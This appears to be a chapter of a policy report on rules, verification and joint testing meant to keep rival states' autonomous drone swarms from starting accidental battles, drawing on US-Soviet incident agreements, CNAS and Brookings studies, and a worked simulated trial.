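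In June 1989 the two countries added an Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities. It covers four situations: troops or aircraft straying into the other side's territory, lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, harmful interference with command networks, and obstruction in jointly designated "special caution areas". When one of these occurs, commanders must contact each other using radio frequencies and phrases listed in an annex, stop the activity, and settle the matter without force. The provisions on lasers and command networks suit automated forces well, because a laser can blind the sensor the software relies on, and interference can cut off the person who would veto a shot. The Soviet Union broke up less than two years after the agreement took effect, so there is little evidence of how it would work under strain.

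The Chinese and American navies were among 21 that approved the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in 2014. The voluntary code sets out signals and standard phrases. Under the code, captains should keep a safe distance and avoid aiming weapons or fire-control radars at other ships. Later that year the two countries signed a memorandum on air and sea encounters that refers to the code. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer still came within about 40 metres of the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea.

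Rules can also make a clash less deadly without preventing it. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their disputed border, and when their troops fought there in 2020, they used fists and clubs. Soldiers died, but Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre judge in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that the agreements probably kept the number of deaths down. But no rule can restrain a state that wants an incident. In March 2023 a Russian jet harassed an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and collided with it, and CNAS doubts that an agreement would have stopped the pilot.

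### Seven rules for automated forces

The choices in earlier sections can be turned into seven rules that two rivals might adopt.

| Rule | Error it addresses | Military cost | Can the rival observe compliance? | Can one side adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distances | Taking a close approach for an attack, with no time to check | Poorer surveillance; less pressure on the rival in disputed waters | Yes, by radar | Partly: it can keep its own forces back, but cannot stop the rival approaching |
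| Zones closed to armed uncrewed systems | Two swarms reacting to each other | Less protection for ships in the zone | Partly: positions are visible, hidden weapons are not | Yes, but it leaves the zone to the rival |
| Signals of autonomy or lost control | Taking a fault for an order | Reveals the system's position and condition | It can see the signal, but not whether it is true | Yes, if the rival knows the signal |
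| Notice of tests and exercises | Taking a drill for an attack | Less secrecy and surprise | Yes, by comparing the notice with events | Yes |
| Minimum wait before counterattack | Answering a false alarm or an accident | The attacker may get another shot | Not in advance | Yes |
| Interception only of incoming weapons | Killing people over a mistaken warning | The launcher survives | Not in advance | Yes |
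| A call before escalation | Misreading the rival's intention | Lost time, and perhaps lost surprise | Yes | No: somebody has to answer |

Keeping swarms farther apart gains the most time. A drone that attacks from 300 metres at 100 metres per second leaves the defender about one second for a check, compared with 48 seconds from 5 kilometres. But a distance rule must settle who gives way. If the northern swarm advances on the southern one, the southern swarm has to retreat or break the rule, and a state could use this to push its rival out of disputed waters. The side that closed the gap should therefore have to withdraw, and both sides' radar tracks would show which side that was. They may still disagree about whether the rule applied. CNAS expects that a clash between China and the United States would most likely occur near China, in waters or airspace that Beijing regards as its own.

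A closed zone is easier to police if it excludes every uncrewed system, because a rival can't see whether a drone is carrying a weapon in a closed bay. But a full ban would also stop unarmed drones from patrolling the zone, and those patrols may reassure both sides. Small craft are also hard to find. If patrols have an independent 80% chance of detecting each intruding drone, a single drone slips through one time in five, but ten have almost no chance of all staying hidden. The rule therefore works better against swarms, which are the greater danger, than against lone drones.

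A ship that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day. CNAS wants uncrewed systems to have an equivalent signal for lost control. An enemy could send the signal falsely before an attack, so a crew should still intercept a drone that shows it and keeps coming. After that, the signal should serve only as a reason not to fire at the ship that launched the drone, so that an attacker gains little by sending it falsely.

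A signal that a drone is operating autonomously is less useful. It might warn a captain that nobody will hear a radio call to the drone, but the captain can't tell whether the signal is true. It could also invite provocation, which CNAS notes a rival may use to learn how an uncrewed system's software responds.

The agreement between Washington and Moscow to announce launches of long-range missiles at least 24 hours ahead, in force since 1988, is a strong precedent for giving notice of tests. Notice helps only if it reaches the people and software that judge the warning, and it did not reach them before the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995. An attacker could also use an announced exercise to disguise a real attack, so the notice should state the number of launches, the area and the time, and the software should discount only the launches that match it.

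The minimum wait and the interception-only rule prevent a state's own mistakes even if the rival never learns of them. Reassuring the rival is harder. If the rival sees a swarm hold its fire through 30 provocations in a row, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the swarm does so at least 90% of the time. But that conclusion applies only to similar provocations and to the software in use at the time, and an update or a crisis could change the swarm's behaviour.

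Whether a rule requiring a call before escalation works depends on the relationship between the governments. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Beijing has often turned down American requests for military contact, and CNAS thinks Beijing treats such contact as a reward for good behaviour. In February 2023, after an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The rule must therefore cover unanswered calls. For example, a force could keep intercepting whatever approaches it but delay any counterattack until ten minutes after it first tried to call.

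Two swarms at close range finish fighting before anyone can make a call. The distance rule therefore has to prevent the clash, because the call can only prevent a second one.

### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre propose an autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous systems behave where rival forces meet. They also suggest marking systems to show how autonomous they are, closing some areas to autonomous systems, and holding direct talks between the two militaries. In those talks, a state about to send an autonomous vessel into contested waters could explain how the vessel will behave, and the other side could ask questions.

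They want this because machines lack the judgment that governments rely on in a crisis. A captain can follow an order such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war" in a situation nobody foresaw, while an autonomous vessel follows its program even when the program no longer makes sense. If the vessel fires, the rival cannot tell whether a president wanted the shot. If it has lost its communications link, its own government may be unable to recall it, so fighting could go on after both sides want a ceasefire.

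The 1972 text would need substantial rewriting for software. Captains can judge what "well clear" means from the weather and the other ship's behaviour, but a program needs a number. If one side's programmers choose 500 metres and the rival's choose 2 kilometres, the first side's drone could approach to 1 kilometre and comply with its own rule while breaking the rival's. Both sides would have to publish the number, or the agreement would create the kind of misunderstanding it was meant to prevent.

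The sides should publish how their drones navigate and signal, but keep the details of self-defence secret. If a state announces that its drones fire at anything that comes within 200 metres, a rival can hover at 210 metres and film them safely, or push a fishing boat across the line. A state could still announce limits on self-defence that it wants the rival to rely on, such as a promise that its drones never fire on crewed ships without a commander's order.

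Captains also had a personal reason to obey the 1972 agreement, because a collision could sink their own ship and drown their crew. An agreement on autonomous systems would partly lose this advantage, since the owner of a cheap drone has much less reason to be careful. Horowitz and Scharre add that under any code of conduct, a state that holds back its own forces could be exposed if the other side cheats. They think this is a bigger problem for democracies, which tend to comply with what they sign. For that reason, they expect a looser code to be easier to agree on than a strict one.

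### What a rival could check

According to the CNAS study, a rival can verify things such as a drone's position, speed, lights and markings, the signals it broadcasts, and in some cases the weapons it carries. The rival cannot verify things such as whether a person or a program is in control, when the drone would use force, how its government would react to losing it, and whether it carries a nuclear weapon. CNAS advises negotiators to focus on what can be verified, because when trust is low, a promise that nobody can check creates suspicion even if both sides are keeping it.

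That advice leaves out the minimum wait and the rule limiting automated responses to interception, which matter most once a warning arrives. Inspectors could in principle read the software that contains these rules. But a state would be reluctant to let a rival study its code, and it could change the code within minutes after the inspectors left, perhaps by altering one number.

Altmann and Sauer instead propose examining what the weapons did. Each state would keep sealed records of its weapons' actions, which investigators could open after an incident. One way to seal a record is with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the data. Changing one pixel of a video produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second video with the same fingerprint. A drone could send the fingerprint of its recording to a neutral body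 within moments, while its owner kept the recording itself secret. If investigators later asked for the recording, they would calculate its fingerprint again and check that it matched the one sent earlier.

After the battle between the northern and southern swarms, investigators could compare the times in both sides' sealed records and trace the first shot back to the misread sun glint. If they did this within a day or two, leaders might learn the cause before deciding whether to retaliate. A recording's fingerprint can be as short as 32 bytes, so a drone could send it even over a poor link, but the recording itself would need a copy elsewhere in case the drone was destroyed.

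A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the record since the drone sealed it, but a state could still feed the recorder false data or leave some weapons without a recorder. Random checks would help catch repeated cheating. If investigators could open 10% of the records, chosen at random, they would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 violations, but only a 10% chance of catching a single one. The checks would do little to deter a state that wants to break the rule just once, at the start of a war, so sealed records are better suited to explaining accidents than to stopping planned attacks.

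China's attitude to verification is another obstacle. According to CNAS, China tends to think verification favours the stronger side, and it prefers arrangements among many states. It also says China wants trust to come before inspections, while Western governments hope inspections will create trust. Rules that each navy can check with its own radar avoid this dispute because no country has to admit inspectors.

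### The CNAS plan and its exercise

CNAS recommends that the United States start with a unilateral declaration, coordinated with allies and partners that have accepted the code for unplanned encounters. Washington would then negotiate small changes to its existing agreements with China, followed by a fuller set of measures. These would give uncrewed craft radio frequencies for communicating with crewed ones, discourage both sides from blinding the sensors that drones use to avoid collisions, and bar nuclear weapons from uncrewed ships, aircraft and submarines.

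Either side could exempt its uncrewed systems from every rule except the nuclear one, at any time and for as long as it liked. This would make the agreement much easier to sign, but a state could drop the rules when they were needed most. Announcing an exemption might also frighten the rival, who would wonder why the state suddenly wanted one. Requiring 48 hours' notice would reduce both problems, because the rival could ask for an explanation and move its forces apart while the rules still applied.

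CNAS tested its options in a tabletop exercise, a game in which players talk through their decisions in a hypothetical crisis. The study warns that one or both sides may set such measures aside in a full-blown crisis between the United States and China, because leaders may want to use uncrewed systems as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, a way to show resolve without killing anyone. A government that can shoot down a drone instead of sinking a ship will not want a rule that removes that choice.

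One exercise can't show how often this would happen, but the reasoning is convincing. It also suggests which rules would last longest. The first rules leaders dropped would probably be those that protect drones from harassment, because leaders would want to harass drones. They would have less reason to drop a ban on automatic fire at crewed ships, since they could still use drones to send signals.

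CNAS argues that measures which fail in a crisis are still worth having if they make a crisis less likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the danger in a typical year comes from ordinary encounters and half from full crises, and that the rules remove 60% of the danger in ordinary encounters but have no effect once a crisis begins. The total danger falls by 30%. If fewer incidents also make crises 20% rarer, it falls by 40%. The rules would then be useful despite failing in a crisis, though 60% of the danger would remain.

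### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

In September 2026 Brookings, another Washington think tank, published *Advancing human control of military AI*. In it, Melanie Sisson and a co-author named Jiang gave an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take on the acceptable use of AI in national security.

The two governments took a smaller step the same month, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, when they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Neither text defines an incident. The White House gave no date for the channel to open, and as late as 10 November Treasury Secretary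 Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting it up.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* were mostly thinking of civilian emergencies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to justify a call. Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If either affected nuclear command systems, she said, word should quickly reach both leaders. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, expected the November talks to cover how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly to report them.

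The channel could help if a runaway program damaged a power grid and the victim suspected an attack. It is currently much less suited to communication between two fleets. The dialogue began within the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and Bessent leads it on the American side. A frigate captain with 38 seconds to launch an interceptor needs a shared radio frequency and a list of agreed phrases. The 2026 announcement provided neither, unlike the 1989 agreement.

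The two sides promised another exchange, "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to involve humans in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would go beyond the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control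 but does not mention military operations.

Even as Bessent describes it, the understanding would hardly affect the rules discussed here. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the governments still have to decide which actions count as major and how much human involvement is enough. One drone shooting at another is not a major operation by any ordinary definition, but it could lead to one.

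### Whether only a ban would remove the danger

Many campaigners and some scholars, including Altmann and Sauer, want states to prohibit autonomous weapons. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026. Supporters of a ban argue that rules of conduct keep the swarms farther apart and make misunderstandings rarer, but the swarms can still fire within a second, and the rules may lapse in the crisis for which states need them. They also argue that if a person had to approve every attack, a glint could not start a battle in less than two seconds.

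CNAS replies that large numbers of such weapons at sea and in the air now look inevitable. Some weapons in service already choose their own targets, including the Israeli Harpy and an American anti-ship missile. Remotely controlled and autonomous drones differ mostly in their software, so a rival could not tell which it was facing. Each side also expects the other to jam its communications in a war, which would make a drone that must wait for approval useless. CNAS therefore considers rules of conduct more productive than trying to ban the weapons.

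The argument from software is the strongest of these, but it also counts against some of the rules, since a minimum wait is no easier to observe than a ban on autonomy. The claim of inevitability is weaker because it is a forecast, and governments that accept it help to make it true. Jamming gives militaries a reason to want autonomy in a war, but it doesn't justify leaving a swarm on peacetime patrol free to fire at a ship.

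If states obeyed a ban, it would remove the fastest route from a false warning to a battle. That would be a large gain, but some danger would remain. Operators of remotely controlled drones 300 metres apart would still have no time to think, and the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner even though people made every decision. States would still need rules on minimum distances, signals and advance notice to deal with the slower routes.

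Rules of conduct are the better place to start, because rivals can watch each other keep them and one side can begin alone. But negotiators should also include, from the outset, a narrow ban on automatic fire at crewed ships, crewed aircraft and targets on land. Navies could still intercept missiles and drones. Even a single breach would be hard to hide, because the victims would know they had been fired at, and sealed records could help to show whether a person had ordered the shot.

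## Testing the rules together with a rival

Two governments could agree on every rule in the previous section and still not know whether their forces would behave safely when they met, because each side would have tested its software only against a rival that its own engineers had invented. To learn more, the two would have to run their rules against each other before a crisis. But Altmann and Sauer write that interactions between opposing swarms "could not be tested or trained for beforehand".

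### Whether a test is possible

They base this claim on the fact that nobody can work out all the possible outcomes in advance. They also doubt that a ban on autonomous weapons could be verified, because states keep their software secret and can change it quickly, and both reasons apply here too. A sceptic might add that a rival who watched a test would learn how to exploit what it saw.

States will almost certainly keep their code secret, but they can test together without sharing it. Testers need to know what a force does in a given situation, and they can observe that without reading the program. For some tests, they do not need the real forces either. To check whether two agreed rules would together lead to fighting, engineers from both sides can write a simple program for each rule and run the two together.

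A rival can exploit joint tests, and the risk depends on who chooses the situations. Suppose a rival wants to know how close a drone can come before the other side's swarm opens fire, and the distance is between 0 and 5 kilometres. The rival sends a simulated drone to 2.5 kilometres. If the swarm holds fire, the distance must be shorter, so the next drone goes to 1.25 kilometres. Each attempt halves the remaining range, and after ten attempts the rival knows the distance to within 5 metres. If a referee picks the situations instead, and announces only whether the whole series passed, the rival gets a single yes or no. The referee can show any failure privately to the side whose software caused it.

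The objection that software used in war will differ from software shown in a test is harder to answer. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. A military program could also recognise an exercise, for example from the absence of jamming. Even an honest state will update its software many times between the test and a war. This objection badly weakens any test meant to show how a rival's real forces would act, but it does not weaken a test of a rule that both sides have written down, because the rule stays the same until they agree to change it.

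Testers could never try every possible encounter, but a large enough sample of simulated encounters can put an upper limit on the failure rate, as an earlier section showed. Engineers can't test airliners or power stations in every possible situation either, and they test them anyway. A good rule also reduces what testers have to try. If drones may fire only at incoming projectiles, testers do not have to try every manoeuvre that might look threatening, because no manoeuvre permits a shot. They still have to check that the software can tell a projectile from a drone.

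The claim is therefore right about the full wartime behaviour of two real forces, which nobody will be able to test in advance, but it is too strong for an agreed rule in a limited kind of encounter.

### Two swarms that did meet

Opposing drone swarms had already fought mock battles five months before Altmann and Sauer published their article. In April 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the Service Academies Swarm Challenge at Camp Roberts in California. Student teams from the US military, naval and air force academies competed, and the Naval Academy won. Each team wrote tactics for a swarm of up to 25 small drones, some with fixed wings and some with rotors. Two swarms at a time fought 30-minute battles inside a block of airspace 500 metres wide. The drones were unarmed and scored hits by "tagging" opponents with simulated shots. Teams also earned points by landing drones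 at the other team's base.

The challenge shows that opponents can develop tactics separately and then try them against each other in real wind and with real radio faults, without hurting anyone. This was possible because one authority supplied the aircraft, marked out the airspace, defined a hit and kept the score, and all three teams worked for the same government. Rival states would have to agree to create such an authority. They would also need a different aim, because the students were trying to win a battle that everyone knew had begun. A trial of response rules has to start in peacetime, include false warnings and give teams credit for holding fire.

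### Five forms of joint exercise

Rivals can choose how much a joint exercise reveals about their real forces. The table lists five forms of exercise, roughly in order of how much each could reveal if the sides used their own software and vehicles.

| Form | What it could show | What it would leak | How a side could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise with officials | Whether both sides read the rule the same way | Officials' habits of thought | Players act more calmly than their government would |
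| Shared simulation with generic rules | Whether the agreed rules start a fight when they meet | Very little | Insist on assumptions that favour its own forces |
| Encrypted computation that reveals only the outcome | Whether two secret rules clash | The outcome, and whatever the rival can infer from it | Enter a rule that it does not use |
| Each side's sealed program, run by a neutral host | How the submitted software behaves | Reactions in the test; the program itself if the host is careless | Submit special software, or software that recognises the test |
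| Unarmed vehicles at sea or in the air | Effects of glare, weather, radio faults and real sensors | Speed, radar signature, radio signals, manoeuvres | Keep its best vehicles at home, or steer by hidden remote control |

A tabletop exercise, like the one CNAS used to try out its proposals, is cheap and can expose a dangerous misunderstanding within an hour. For example, if a rule allows return fire "after an attack", American players might count a laser that blinds a drone's camera as an attack, while Chinese players might think the rule requires an explosion. The two sides can then rewrite the rule. However, a tabletop exercise cannot reproduce an exchange of fire that takes two seconds.

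Rivals can test the agreed rules together in a shared simulation. Engineers from both sides write the rules as short programs, give each side the same imaginary drones and sensors, and let both sides inspect everything. Since none of it describes a real weapon, there is little to steal. Disputes are most likely to be about assumptions. A state with poor sensors might insist on assuming an unrealistically low false-alarm rate, because a realistic one would make its preferred rule look unsafe. The engineers can run the simulation with each side's figures and see whether the result changes.

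In a sealed-program test, each side gives a neutral host its software in a form that a computer can run but people cannot easily read. Before the test, each side publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its program so that neither can switch versions partway through. The host runs both programs through the same encounter, passes messages between them and reports only the results the sides have agreed to release.

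Few governments would trust a host with a weapon's program, even a well-sealed one, because a skilled engineer with enough time can often reconstruct how it works. A safer arrangement would let each side bring its own computer and take it home again. Only a small amount of simulated data, such as positions, detections and shots, would pass between the machines. The host would keep both machines in a shielded room so that no one could control them by radio. Each side would keep possession of its code, but the host would have to take more on trust.

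Encrypted computation, which cryptographers call secure multiparty computation, goes further by doing without a trusted host. The basic method is to split each secret number into parts that look random. In a simple example, the northern side's number is 300, the southern side's is 200, and every sum keeps only its last three digits. North splits 300 into 850 and 450, which add up to 1,300, or 300 once the first digit is dropped. It keeps the 850 and sends South the 450. South splits 200 into 570 and 630, keeps the 570 and sends North the 630. North then adds 850 and 630 and gets 480, while South adds 450 and 570 and gets 20. They publish these results, which add up to 500, the sum of the two secrets, and neither side has had to show its number to anyone.

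However, North can now subtract its own 300 from 500 and learn South's secret, even though the encryption worked. Designers of a military test would have to choose an answer that reveals much less, such as whether anyone fired in a series of 1,000 encounters. Comparing numbers and following a rule also takes many more exchanges than adding, so the method suits a rule with a few inputs far better than a neural network that processes video. Outside the laboratory, about 1,200 Danish sugar-beet farmers used the method in 2008 to set a market price without revealing their bids.

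Neither sealing nor encryption can show that a side submitted the software it would use in war. If the program is fake, the test result is worthless even if the host is honest and the mathematics is flawless. These methods therefore do little to expose a government that intends to cheat, and are most useful when both governments want to find faults without revealing how their weapons work.

Live trials with unarmed drones test what a simulation may get wrong, such as how often sunlight on a wing looks like a flame. They also leak the most information, and third countries can listen in. A collision or a stray drone could cause the kind of incident the trial was meant to prevent, so both sides would have to give notice, stay away from disputed waters and let any crew stop the trial.

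### Missile defence exercises with Russia

The United States and Russia have already used the shared-simulation approach. In September 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin started a programme of joint exercises in defence against short- and medium-range missiles. The first took place in Colorado in 1996 and the second in Moscow in 1998. About 80 Americans and 32 Russians took part in a ten-day exercise that ended in Colorado Springs in February 2001, according to Arms Control Association's *Joint U.S.-Russian TMD Exercise Conducted* (2001). The exercise cost $735,000. Both sides used the same generic missile defences in a computer simulation, which limited the risk of exposing real capabilities. The main purpose was to settle common procedures for communicating and working together. The two countries planned a second phase in Texas the following year, with limited field tests.

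NATO and Russia then ran their own series of joint exercises. NATO (2008) lists exercises in the United States in 2004, the Netherlands in 2005, Moscow in 2006 and Ottobrunn, near Munich, in January 2008. In the earlier exercises, participants practised commanding missile defences during an operation, and in 2008 they practised the planning beforehand. The Arms Control Association reported that, after one of the early exercises, a NATO official said it had gone "very well", although the procedures needed some refinement.

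The exercises remained largely computer-based. NATO (2006) expected a first live field exercise in autumn 2007, but the list of exercises published in January 2008 does not include one. The two sides suspended this cooperation in August 2008, after Russia's war with Georgia. They resumed talks in 2010 and held a fifth exercise at Ottobrunn in March 2012 to compare options for defending Europe (NATO, 2012). According to a draft summary reported in Inside Defense's *Joint NATO-Russia Command of Missile Shield Favored in Simulated Drill*, the defence worked better when both sides ran it from a single command centre.

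Despite that finding, cooperation between the governments broke down. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021), NATO proposed two joint centres in May 2012, President Vladimir Putin dissolved his working group on the subject in October 2013, and the Pentagon suspended military contacts with Russia over Crimea in March 2014. NATO ended all practical cooperation with Russia the next month (NATO, 2014).

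The method used in these exercises is an encouraging precedent for testing response rules. Former enemies sat at linked computers and used identical invented weapons without revealing their secrets. But they were defending together against a third party's missiles, and neither side had to show how it would react to the other. A trial between rivals would require more trust, and even these exercises ended because of a regional war.

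### The warning centre that never opened

The Joint Data Exchange Center would have addressed the problem of false alarms more directly. Clinton and Yeltsin announced it in September 1998, and the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) set out the details. American and Russian officers would work side by side in Moscow and share data on missile launches detected by their own countries' warning systems, almost immediately if possible. They would report the time, place and direction of a launch and the general type of missile, but not which sensor had detected it. Before regular work began, the two sides would spend up to 100 days testing the equipment, software and procedures together. They would also agree on a procedure for resolving ambiguous launches.

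A temporary version worked for a few days over New Year 2000, when both governments feared that the date change would confuse their computers. Nineteen Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado Springs and watched for false warnings. Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* points out that they did so despite bitter arguments over Russia's war in Chechnya.

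The permanent centre stalled first over taxes and liability, and then over larger disputes. The memorandum had left taxes for later and barred construction until the two sides agreed on who would pay for any damage. In 2001 a Pentagon official said that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on imported equipment and accept liability for the building work, according to a report from the time on the Fox News website (2015). American officials feared that agreeing would set a precedent elsewhere. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) add in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that the new Bush administration put missile defence ahead of reducing risks jointly. Talks continued under President Barack Obama, but the two sides gave up after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

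Geoffrey Forden, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the centre would have failed anyway, because Russian officers would not believe American data in a crisis. The Cato Institute's *Reducing a Common Danger* makes the same argument and recommends helping Russia repair its own warning satellites instead. The objection is strong against a centre that supplies data during a crisis, since an attacker would have good reason to send false reassurance. It is weaker against a joint test in peacetime, because each side can check the results for itself and neither has to believe the other while missiles may be in the air.

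### Meetings that survived

Far less ambitious arrangements have lasted longer, such as the yearly meetings of the American and Russian navies under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The two navies met in 2016 although they had broken off regular contact over Crimea, and the American side used the meeting to complain about close passes by Russian ships and aircraft, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016). Alberque and colleagues count only three missed years, 1994, 2004 and 2014. The U.S. Navy says the pandemic also prevented the 2020 meeting. There is less public evidence of particular meetings since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

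Alberque and colleagues suggest that the agreement has survived because the navies negotiated it and run it themselves, somewhat apart from politics. More generally, they find that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries have outlasted broad and intrusive ones, which have often failed. This favours jointly testing one rule in a small annual trial, added to an existing meeting, over creating a new centre with its own building and staff.

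These meetings also examine what real crews did, which a simulation cannot do. Two states with drones at sea could bring recordings of the year's closest encounters, replay them with the agreed rule and see whether it would have fired. But the meetings' long history does not prove that they prevent incidents, and according to SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023), it is unclear how well existing arrangements will deal with them.

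The United States and China have less to build on. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019. In such talks, former officials and retired officers can play through a crisis without committing their governments. But participants publish few details, and there is no public sign that any have tested two sides' response rules against each other. These exercises are a reasonable place to agree on definitions, but they are weak evidence that either military would take part in a technical trial.

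Secrecy would be a particular obstacle to joint testing with China. According to Alberque and colleagues, China has resisted a formal agreement with the United States on announcing missile launches, citing operational security and the risk of intelligence gathering. But it notified the United States before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in 2024, which suggests it will share limited information when that suits it. A simulation with generic rules would require China to disclose even less, since it needs no facts about Chinese forces.

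### A worked trial

Suppose two rival navies agree to test what happens after a false launch signal. They build a shared simulation in which each has a group of ships behind a screen of drones. The simulator gives one side a false signal, and that side's drones spread out at once. In one in five encounters, the other side's software mistakes this movement for an attack, so that side also has a false warning.

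Each side can check a warning with a second sensor, which reports over a data link. The figures that follow are invented. Within 5 seconds of a false warning, the sensor clears it in 90% of cases, wrongly confirms it in 1%, and has returned no result in the other 9%. After 60 seconds, these figures are 98%, 1% and 1%. After a real launch, the sensor confirms the attack within 5 seconds in 95% of cases.

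The engineers write two generic rule sets. Under "fire unless cleared", a force shoots at the supposed attacker when the waiting time ends, unless the second sensor has cleared the warning. Under "hold unless confirmed", it shoots only if the sensor has confirmed the attack. Under both, the force decides once whether to shoot, after a wait of 0, 5 or 60 seconds, but its ships can intercept a real incoming missile without waiting. The engineers then repeat every encounter with both sides' data links cut.

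Before the first run, the two navies sign three pass marks:

- When nobody has attacked, either side fires in at most 2% of encounters, whether the links are working or cut.
- Ships launch an interceptor at every real missile.
- When the links are working, a force under real attack returns fire before the attacker's second volley, 40 seconds after the first, in at least 90% of encounters.

If the northern side gets the false signal, uses "hold unless confirmed" and waits 5 seconds, it fires by mistake 1% of the time. The southern side gets a false warning in 20% of encounters. If it uses "fire unless cleared", it fires by mistake after 10% of those warnings, or in 2% of encounters. The chance that at least one side fires is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 3%. The same calculation gives the other results.

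| Side that gets the false signal | Other side | No wait | 5 seconds | 60 seconds | Links cut, any wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire unless cleared | Fire unless cleared | 100% | 12% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Fire unless cleared | Hold unless confirmed | 100% | 10% | 2.2% | 100% |
| Hold unless confirmed | Fire unless cleared | 20% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Hold unless confirmed | Hold unless confirmed | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0% |

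The two sides meet all three criteria only when both wait 5 seconds and hold fire unless the sensor confirms an attack. With no wait, they never fire by mistake, but they also never return fire at a real attacker, because the sensor has no time to confirm the attack. With a 60-second wait, they return fire only after the attacker has launched a second volley.

Under "fire unless cleared", a longer wait helps a great deal while the links work, but it doesn't help when they are cut, because no message can arrive to stop the shot. In this trial, what a force does when it receives no message matters more than how long it waits, so negotiators who argued only about the number of seconds would miss the more important factor.

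A side that holds its fire can also end up in a battle because of its opponent's rule. With no waiting time, a side using "hold unless confirmed" never fires, but one encounter in five still ends in shooting if the opponent uses "fire unless cleared". Neither navy could have measured this alone without guessing the other's rule.

Under the winning combination, a force under real attack with its links cut intercepts missiles but does not return fire by itself, so an attacker would want to jam the links first. A commander could still order return fire, but some navies may find this limit unacceptable. They should say so while they are setting the marks, because once the results are in, whichever side dislikes them can claim that 3% was always good enough.

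About 3,000 runs of each combination would reliably distinguish a failure rate of 1.2% from one above 2%. The least certain assumption is that one movement in five looks like an attack. It hardly affects the winning combination, whose rate of mistaken shooting stays just under 2% even if the other side misreads every movement. It matters more when only one side holds its fire, because the 3% result becomes 6% if half of all movements look like attacks. Fifty live flights with unarmed drones could narrow down the one-in-five figure. If the software misread ten of them, the true rate would probably be between about 11% and 33%.

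### What a pass would tell each side

A pass in this trial would be evidence about the agreed rule, but it would not show that either navy had installed the rule, would keep it through the next software update or would leave it switched on in a crisis. Suppose the northern navy follows the rule and waits 5 seconds, and a false signal reaches the southern navy. Shooting follows in 1.2% of cases if the south also follows the rule, and in 10% if it secretly uses "fire unless cleared". If the north thinks there is an 80% chance that the south complies, the overall risk of shooting is about 3%, which is above the pass mark. The north would have to be about 91% sure that the south complies to bring the risk down to 2%.

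To learn how real forces would behave, the two sides have to test drones from those forces. Each side could choose some of the other's drones at random, with a neutral referee taking charge of them at once, before anyone can alter their software. The referee would then fly them, unarmed, through the same encounters. If 30% of a navy's drones carried software that broke the rule, a random choice of eight would include at least one of them 94% of the time. The software might still detect the trial and follow the rule only then, so the referee should make some flights look like ordinary patrols. Few navies would accept any of this today, and a rival could learn a lot about a drone from watching it fly.

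Rivals can therefore begin one kind of test without waiting for the other. They can start with the shared simulation, which reveals almost nothing to the other side and can show that a proposed rule is dangerous even if everyone obeys it. They can then compare the rule with recorded encounters at their yearly meetings. If they never test each other's drones, each side should treat the other's compliance as uncertain and limit any automatic fire to incoming weapons.
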